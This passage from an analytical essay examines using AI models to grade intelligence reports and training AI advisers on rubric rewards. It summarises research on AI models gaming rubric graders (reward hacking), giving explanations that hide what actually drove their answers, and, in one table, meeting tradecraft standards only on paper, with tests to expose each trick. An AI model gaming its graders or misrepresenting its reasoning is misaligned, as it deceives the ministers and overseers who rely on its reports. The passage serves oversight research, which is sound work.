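independent ones. When the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), three raters are worth three. When they are identical (ρ = 1), three are worth one. Suppose that the errors of three copies of a model have a correlation of 0.8. Then

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.8} = \frac{3}{2.6} \approx 1.15$$

A hundred copies would be worth about 1.25, and adding more would make almost no difference, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ.

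Agreement between copies also makes a grader look more reliable than it is. If each copy is as good as one of the Melbourne raters, 36.6% of the variance in its scores comes from real differences between reports and 63.4% from error. If the copies share 80% of that error, their scores have 36.6 + 0.8 × 63.4 ≈ 87% of their variance in common. An agency that measured agreement between copies would then get an ICC of 0.87, which is "excellent" by the usual convention. But the average of three copies' scores would have a real reliability of only 0.40, compared with about 0.6 for three people.

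Using different models helps, though less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula the nine were worth about 2.2 independent graders. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent graders of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. The best single model did at least as well as the panel.

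Other estimates vary. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten graders are worth 3.5 independent ones and found that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) estimates that a panel of any size is worth at most 1.4 to 2 independent graders, depending on the dataset. None of these studies used intelligence reports, where the shared errors could be larger or smaller. Even so, if three models approve a report, an agency should count that as much less than three opinions.

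### What a model can check

A grader that sees only the report can check something about every standard, but rarely the most important thing.

| Standard | From the text alone | With sources or earlier reports | With expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Each main judgment has a source and a description of it | The description matches the original | Better sources exist |
| Uncertainty | The report uses a standard probability term and puts confidence in a separate sentence | The evidence justifies the stated confidence | "Likely" is a reasonable estimate |
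| Information, assumption and judgment | Words such as "no choice" present an assumption as fact | The source said what the report claims | The argument depends on an unstated assumption |
| Alternatives | The report assesses at least one | The evidence fits another explanation | A plausible alternative is missing, or the one included is a token |
| Relevance | The report spells out consequences | Earlier reports already covered the point | The consequences matter to these readers |
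| Logic | The report contradicts itself, or its sums are wrong | The analyst left out contrary evidence | A claimed cause could really have that effect |
| Change of view | The report compares its judgment with earlier ones | The comparison is true | New evidence justifies the change |
| Accuracy | The judgment is clear and has a deadline | The judgment goes as far as the evidence allows | The analyst avoided a harder judgment |
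| Visual information | The axes and labels are clear, if the model can read images | The figures match the data | A chart would help these readers |

A grader can apply much of the uncertainty standard, and the parts of the accuracy standard that rule out vagueness, from the text alone. Grading against the standards on sources, on separating information from judgment, and on changes of view depends mainly on other documents. Judging relevance and alternatives takes the most expert knowledge. Judging logic takes the text, other documents, and expert knowledge. A model can find a contradiction in the text, but neither it nor a human rater can spot Norland's missing export contracts without the file.

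A model with access to sources could be more useful than a human rater. A rater from another division has little time to search for evidence that an analyst left out, but a model could search the agency's files each time it graded a report. REASON has a similar purpose. The model would need permission to read the same restricted material as the analyst, and it would have to judge the evidence it found. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that older models often struggled to tell correct information from incorrect in cybersecurity, where reports resemble intelligence analysis.

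Expert knowledge is harder to supply. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada and colleagues (2026) set out to have models evaluate security analysts' reports, and they warn that general models may disagree with people because such reports depend on specialist context. A model's training may cover grain markets in depth but not include which of Norland's customers the minister is about to visit.

### Testing a grader before relying on it

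An agency can find out how well a grader works on its own reports in three stages. Each tests something that the others miss.

The agency draws a random sample of reports, and a panel of experienced raters scores each one. The raters work separately and don't see the model's scores. The agency adjusts the prompt using only some of these reports and tests it on the rest, because a prompt adjusted on all of them might match the raters' scores only on those reports.

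The panel's average is an imperfect benchmark. Even a flawless grader would correlate with it at only √0.608 ≈ 0.78 if the panel had three raters as reliable as those in Melbourne, and at 0.88 if it had six. The fairest comparison is with people, so the agency should leave out one human rater at a time and check whether the model matches the rest of the panel as well as that person does. It should also report whether the model is stricter or more lenient on average, because two sets of scores can rank reports in the same order and still differ by a whole level.

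Raters who agree with each other can all miss the same fault. To test for that, staff copy sound reports and plant one fault in each copy. They might turn one official into "officials", delete the contrary evidence, raise "moderate confidence" to "high" without changing the sources, or replace a serious alternative with an implausible one. The grader then scores the original and the altered copy in separate prompts. It should lower the score for the standard that the fault violates and name the fault in its reasons.

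A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a grader catches faults. A grader that catches 18 out of 20 planted faults has a true rate between about 68% and 99%, while one that catches 90 out of 100 has a true rate between about 82% and 95%. The agency needs about 100 planted faults of each kind, since a grader may be excellent at spotting missing sources but very poor at spotting token alternatives.

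False alarms matter just as much. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports have a serious logical fault, and a grader catches 90% of them but also flags 20% of the sound reports. It would flag 90 faulty reports and 180 sound ones. Two out of three warnings would be wrong, and analysts would soon stop reading them.

Staff should also test the grader by changing a report in ways that don't affect its reasoning. They could add headings such as "Assumptions", pad the text, or have the grader's own model rephrase a human analyst's report without altering its content. If the score rises, the grader is rewarding labels, length or its own style. Staff can also submit a report on a different subject. If it scores well for relevance, the grader isn't assessing relevance properly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates whether a rubric's wording can itself hint at the verdict, whatever the text contains.

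The agency runs the same report through the grader many times, as the study of sentencing reports did with 15 runs for each of 30 reports. It then does this again with small changes to the rubric's wording. If the agency asks the grader which of two reports is better, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends asking again with the order reversed and sending the pair to a person if the answer changes.

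Steady scores are not enough to approve a grader, though large swings are enough to rule one out. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes earlier research on two small models whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. The agency must run all three stages again whenever it changes the model. Otherwise, its analysts' scores could rise just because the new model grades more leniently.

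An AI grader that passed its tests could score every report instead of a few hundred, which would make it harder for officials to retract reports selectively. Whoever controls the prompt could still bias the scores, so outsiders with clearance would need to see the prompt and the test results.

Until an agency has such results, it would do better to use the model for comments than for grades. Van Gelder's "Flaws" method suits this well. The model would flag a particular sentence and explain the objection, and an editor would decide whether the objection was right. Analysts may come to fix what the software flags and stop looking for anything else. Edmondson argues similarly in *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay published by the CIA, that digital platforms in general can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain by rewarding speed and legibility. To check whether analysts are overlooking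 problems the software doesn't flag, an agency could have people continue to grade a random sample of reports without seeing the model's comments.

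## Supervising AI advisers with the standards

AI can write analysis as well as grade it. An AI adviser is a system that produces assessments or recommendations for a decision-maker. Suppose Sudmark's agriculture ministry consults one about whether to build a grain reserve. Ministers can't judge whether the advice was good from results alone, so they could supervise the adviser as agencies supervise analysts, by grading its reports against the tradecraft standards. If a report recommends something, they could also grade it against the policy criteria.

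The ministry could use the grades to screen the adviser's reports, accepting only those that score well. The adviser's developer could also use them as a reward in training, so that the model learns to write whatever earns high grades. Flaws in the rubric matter much more in training, because the model writes many thousands of drafts and adjusts to the grades each time. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train a model on ICD 203 grades. The nearest evidence comes from work on medical advice, science questions and research plans.

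### Process and outcomes in AI training

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a score, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Outcome supervision scores the final result, while process supervision scores the steps that led to it.

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for supervising process in two 2022 texts for the research organisation Ought. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* defines process-based systems as ones built from tasks that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning. *The spectrum* lists policy and forecasts over several decades as work for which outcome data are somewhere between expensive and impossible to get. One of its examples is an AI that advises a business. The AI would learn from the company's later returns under outcome supervision, but under process supervision it would learn to imitate decisions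 that looked good in advance to a human supervisor with AI tools to examine them thoroughly.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also argued that process supervision was safer, because a system can't game a measure of outcomes if nobody uses one. They acknowledged that, in the history of machine learning, systems trained end to end on results had usually outperformed more structured ones. The idea is now also called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), according to *Thoughts on process based supervision*.

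Two experiments in mathematics gave some support to process supervision, which grades each step of a model's reasoning, over outcome supervision, which grades only the final answer. Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that the two methods produced similar numbers of right answers to school word problems, but that fewer of the right answers relied on faulty steps under process supervision. Lightman and colleagues (2023) found that process supervision worked better on harder problems. Young (2026) cites this result in *Lie to Me* as a reason to care whether each step of a model's reasoning is honest.

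Mathematics is a favourable case for process supervision, because people who know the subject usually agree on whether a step is right. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, points out that process supervision needs more expertise than outcome supervision. Anyone can measure how much power a computer chip uses, but only a chip designer can judge the steps that led to the design. In strategic advice, even trained raters disagree about whether a report is logical.

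Ought's proposal also differs from using ICD 203 to train an adviser. Ought's safety argument depends on people understanding what each part of the system does, while someone who grades a finished report sees only the text. If a developer trains a model end to end on that person's grades, the grade is itself an outcome, and the model can learn to game it as it could any other outcome.

### How training on rubric scores works

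Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic method. A strong model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question, drawing on a reference answer. The model in training then writes 16 answers to the question, and a language-model grader decides which items each answer satisfies. One version of the method turns those decisions into a reward with a weighted sum:

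$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer satisfies an item and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the item's weight. Essential items have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a memo on Norland satisfies an essential item and an optional one but fails an important one, its reward is (1 + 0.3) / (1 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.65. Training then raises the probability of answers whose reward is above the average for their group of 16.

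The method works well by the usual measures. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, models trained with its best version scored up to 31% higher than models trained on a grader's overall rating from 1 to 10. But a fixed list of general criteria, used for every question, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Training an adviser on the nine standards alone may therefore work less well than adding criteria specific to each question. A rubric for the Norland question, for example, should also cover whether the report considers the new export contracts.

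*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment to strategic advice, in which a model was trained to write research plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so there were no results to learn from. Instead, a frozen copy of the original model graded them using rubrics drawn from published papers. Each rubric item was tied to seven general guidelines, such as "no overlooked flaws". In tests on a smaller model, removing either the specific items or the general guidelines cut the share of items its plans satisfied from about 30% to about 20%. This suggests that the nine standards could be useful alongside specific criteria.

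Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared the plans that the model wrote for 100 research goals before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and expected it to lead to better research in 73%, but they judged it more feasible in only 36% and clearer in 44%. A ministry would want to know whether training an adviser this way had made it more thorough but also more likely to propose things that officials could not do.

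These gains make the proposal worth taking seriously. But it can work on an adviser whose results nobody can check only if graders can see the faults in a report, the rubric tracks quality, high scores still indicate quality after a system has been optimised for them, and the reasoning in the report is what produced the advice.

### Whether graders see the faults

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with one grader, then had three stronger models from different companies apply the same rubrics to the same answers. They looked at the rubric items that the training grader had just started to credit. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, all three stronger models rejected 39% of that new credit early in the medical training and 65% later, as the model increasingly learned to fool its grader. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B,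 the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied something it should have stated, or mentioned the right topic without making the right point. If the Norland rubric asks for both the official's access and motives, a report that covers only access might pass.

A better grader therefore solves much of this problem, but without the file it still can't spot an omission such as the export contracts.

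### Whether the rubric tracks quality

Even a grader that applies a rubric correctly can prefer the worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three strong models compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the better grader. The judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 points and conciseness by 2.9 points.

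The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid. Listing the facts and caveats that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it can mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation and haven't tested whether changing the balance would fix the problem.

Most of the standards in ICD 203 likewise require the analyst to describe, explain or identify something, and an AI can do all of that at great length. The logic standard is the main exception, since it also penalises contradictions and conclusions that don't follow. In the forecasting tournament, higher-rated rationales were only weakly associated with accuracy, and the people who wrote them were under far less pressure to please a grader than a model in training is.

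### Picking the best of 16 drafts

A weak link between score and quality can still be useful. Suppose the adviser writes 16 drafts of the Norland memo and the ministry keeps the one with the highest score. Assume that scores and quality both follow a normal curve and have a correlation of 0.3. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain in quality is

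$$0.3 \times 1.77 \approx 0.53$$

standard deviations. That would lift an average draft to about the 70th percentile, which is a good return for a few extra dollars of computing.

This assumes that the link between score and quality is as strong among the best-scoring drafts as among the rest. Suppose instead that quality rises with score only up to one standard deviation above the mean, then levels off or even falls. About one draft in six scores above that point, and their extra points could come from padding or well-placed headings.

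| Above the threshold, quality | Best of 16 drafts | Best of 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| keeps rising at the same rate | +0.53 | +0.97 |
| stops rising | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| falls at the same rate | +0.06 | −0.37 |

The figures show expected quality in standard deviations above or below that of a draft with an average score. If quality stops rising, the ministry still gains something from picking the highest-scoring of 16 drafts, but gains nothing more by generating 1,000. If quality falls, a large enough search produces a memo with a very high grade that is worse than an ordinary one.

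The ministry could easily miss this when it tests the rubric. Across all the drafts, the correlation between score and quality would be about 0.25 if quality stopped rising at the top scores and 0.21 if it fell, and either is hard to tell from 0.30 without a very large sample. Most drafts have ordinary scores, and the problem affects only the top-scoring ones, which the ministry would choose. The ministry should therefore check quality separately among those drafts.

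### What happens under pressure

The published experiments most resemble the last row of the table. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model using one judge's grades on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that played no part in training also graded the model. Both judges' scores rose at first. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and began to fall, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

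*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger reversal. Training raised a small model's score on ordinary medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physicians' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

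The researchers traced much of this to the weighted sum. A model that misses the one decision that matters can make up the points with easy extras, just as a report with 0 for logic can do well on the Rating Scale if someone adds up its scores. They could see this before any training by editing answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. An agency could run the same test on its own rubric in an afternoon, by adding an irrelevant source to a Norland memo and then removing the main judgment.

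Several repairs help a little:

- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts related criteria in groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them and avoids a named failure. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.
- Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always pays. The 21-point fall on science questions shrank to about 16 points.
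- Goel and colleagues cap the final plan at 750 words, because rubrics otherwise encourage length.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric during training in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates gaming beforehand and repairs the weaknesses it finds.

Most of these experiments used small models and judged quality with other models instead of real results. A more capable adviser trained on a rubric might improve, or it might game the rubric in ways today's judges don't detect. Its score could rise during training in both cases, so a rising score is poor evidence that the advice is getting better.

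### Whether the reasoning produced the advice

An adviser might reach a conclusion one way and justify it another. Researchers test for this by changing part of the question and asking again.

Young planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the explanation admitted the hint's influence between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the rate was 54%. A rough keyword count found such admissions in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary working but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are the part a minister would read from an AI adviser.

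*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) reports a more realistic test. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system, for instance in a hospital. In their explanations, the models nearly always weighed probabilities against costs. Yet raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased how often they inspected the evidence by at most 21 percentage points. In selected cases where a model had declined to inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the higher probability more than 90% of the time but changed its decision only 30% of the time.

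The way the evidence was presented had the opposite pattern. Describing it as a report that might exist, instead of as scattered records, reversed 48–80% of the selected decisions, but only 20–68% of the explanations mentioned this. Tafveez chose cases where a change was likely to matter, so these rates aren't typical. But they do show that an adviser could write "likely", set out a careful calculation, and make the same recommendation whatever the probability.

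A minister could reasonably use a single report because its argument is good, whoever wrote it. That is a less convincing reason to approve the *system*, because a good argument in this report is evidence about the next one only if the adviser's arguments affect its conclusions. Human analysts fall short here too, as the British experiment with ACH showed, but they were not trained on thousands of graded drafts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which models rewarded for their reasoning learned to write steps that were "convincing but disconnected" from the final answer.

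### Meeting the standards on paper only

An AI adviser can easily appear to meet any of the main standards without actually meeting it, but a reviewer who can run the adviser again can test for most of these tricks simply.

| Standard | How an AI could satisfy it on paper only | What would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | It cites a real document that doesn't support the sentence | Open the document and compare |
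| Uncertainty | It writes "likely" and "moderate confidence" about almost everything | Score the forecasts, and remove the best source to see whether confidence falls |
| Information, assumption and judgment | It states a harmless assumption and hides the important one | Tell it that the stated assumption is false, and see whether the judgment changes as the report says it would |
| Alternatives | It includes a weak alternative and dismisses it for an invented reason | Supply the evidence that the alternative supposedly lacks |
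| Relevance | It adds the client's name to general remarks | Ask on behalf of a different client and compare the reports |
| Logic | It writes a tidy argument for a conclusion it reached in another way | Remove the evidence on which the argument depends |
| Change of view | It credits new evidence for a change that had another cause | Ask again without the new evidence |
| Accuracy | It makes precise forecasts only about easy questions | Have somebody else choose the questions |

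Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried the test for alternatives on small open models. Each model chose between several candidates and said what fact was missing from the profile of one it had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the fact. Rastogi then added the missing fact to other profiles and asked again. In one version, this changed the models' choices significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but results from the other versions were mixed. Even the irrelevant sentence changed some choices, so a reviewer who edits a report's evidence also needs to make an irrelevant edit for comparison.

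### A working procedure

No single check covers all four premises, but an agency could combine five. They differ in what they cost and in what they miss.

A review of an AI adviser's work would begin with the cited sources. A US Air Force unit warns on Air University's site that a language model may invent sources, so software should first confirm that each one exists. A second model can then compare each claim with the passage behind it, and a person can check a sample. This takes little effort for public documents, but for secret ones the checker needs the same access as the adviser. These checks won't find evidence that the adviser left out, so the agency should also run a separate search for contrary evidence.

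Next, staff extract every forecast that will resolve and score it when it does. The adviser should give a probability for each one. A forecast such as "there is a 70% chance that Norland will restrict wheat exports before 1 July" is easy to score, and so are smaller, earlier ones, such as whether the state trading firm will cancel a contract by May. Staff should add their own questions, because the adviser could otherwise pad its record with easy ones. The main drawback is the wait for forecasts to resolve. Staff also can't use the scores to judge how much weight to give poor households, or what would have happened under the options the ministry rejected.

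The third check uses criteria that the developer never sees. Experts write perhaps a third of the rubric separately, and the agency uses that part only to test the finished adviser. This is how the medical researchers discovered that their model had got worse. The experts' time is the largest expense, though a model could write the first draft. Goel and colleagues' experts rated 84% of automatically extracted rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. Hidden criteria miss any fault that nobody thought of. If the developer keeps submitting new versions until one passes, the hidden criteria become a target too, and the agency needs new ones.

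Then the agency varies the client's stated preference, asking about Norland 30 times with a note that the minister hopes to build the reserve and 30 times with a note that the minister hopes to avoid the expense. The estimated chance of restrictions should be the same in both sets. If the adviser's estimates usually vary by about ten points from one run to the next, 60 runs have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven points. The recommendation is harder to judge. It may properly change if the minister gives more weight to poor households, which is a decision about values, but it shouldn't change just because the minister already likes the reserve.

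This test is cheap. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026, *Would this change your answer?*) built software that investigates a model's behaviour by running 5 to 15 such edits, and a complete investigation cost about $1–2. Testing long reports would cost more. The test misses any bias that affects both versions of the note equally, and it could also miss bias in an adviser that behaves well only when a question looks like a test.

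Finally, independent graders read a random sample, plus some of the top-scoring reports. They should include people and models from other developers, and none should have taken part in training. Even independent graders can share blind spots. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the one they trained with, so they used it only at intervals. People cost even more but are hard to replace, since Goel and colleagues' panel of models agreed with their experts only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.30).

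If the independent graders' scores start to fall during training, the developer should stop and go back to an earlier version. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 because a stronger grader's scores had started to diverge from the training grader's at around step 120. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of when the outside judges' scores did.

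The developer should train on only some of the five checks. Forecast scores and source checks are the best candidates for the reward, because they depend on facts outside the report. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites research in which a mixture of checkable answers and rubric scores beat either alone. But forecast scores shouldn't be the whole reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only final answers teaches models to find them by guessing and checking. The hidden criteria, the preference test and the independent graders are more useful if the agency keeps them for approval, because the adviser will have had no chance to learn them.

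### Why an AI may be easier to supervise than a person

Much of this procedure would be impossible with human analysts, who would notice if they were asked the same question 60 times with a different note from the minister each time. An AI adviser can start afresh on every run, so its supervisors can remove a source, reverse an assumption or hide last month's report to find out what its judgment depends on.

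An AI adviser can also build a forecasting record much faster than a human analyst. It takes about 420 of an analyst's 80% judgments to tell whether they come true 80% of the time or only 75%, and an analyst who makes ten a year would need 42 years. An AI could answer thousands of questions in a day. If 420 of its 80% judgments were reasonably independent and resolved within a month, its supervisors could run the same test at the end of that month. They could run it sooner by asking about past events, provided that neither the model's training data nor its search tools reveal the outcomes.

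Explanations may also improve. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at identifying which changes to a text would alter their own decisions, although some prompts made the explanations more convincing without making them more faithful. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to kinds of prompts they had not been trained on. An adviser with that skill could tell a minister what would change its recommendation, and staff could check by making that change and asking again.

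An agency could use an AI adviser to test whether well-graded analysis is more accurate, a question nobody has settled with human analysts. For each of several hundred questions, the adviser would write 16 reports, each with its own probability. Graders who didn't know the outcome would score them all. Once the questions resolved, researchers would compare the Brier score of the best-graded report with that of a report chosen at random from the same 16. Both reports would come from the same writer and concern the same event, so neither the writer's ability nor the difficulty of the question could explain any difference in accuracy. If the best-graded reports were no more accurate, the agency would know not to choose or train an adviser on those grades alone.

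Such a study would mostly cover questions that resolve within months. An adviser that is accurate about next month's grain exports may still be wrong about whether Sudmark will need a reserve in ten years, and the ministry could judge that longer forecast only by the quality of its reasoning.
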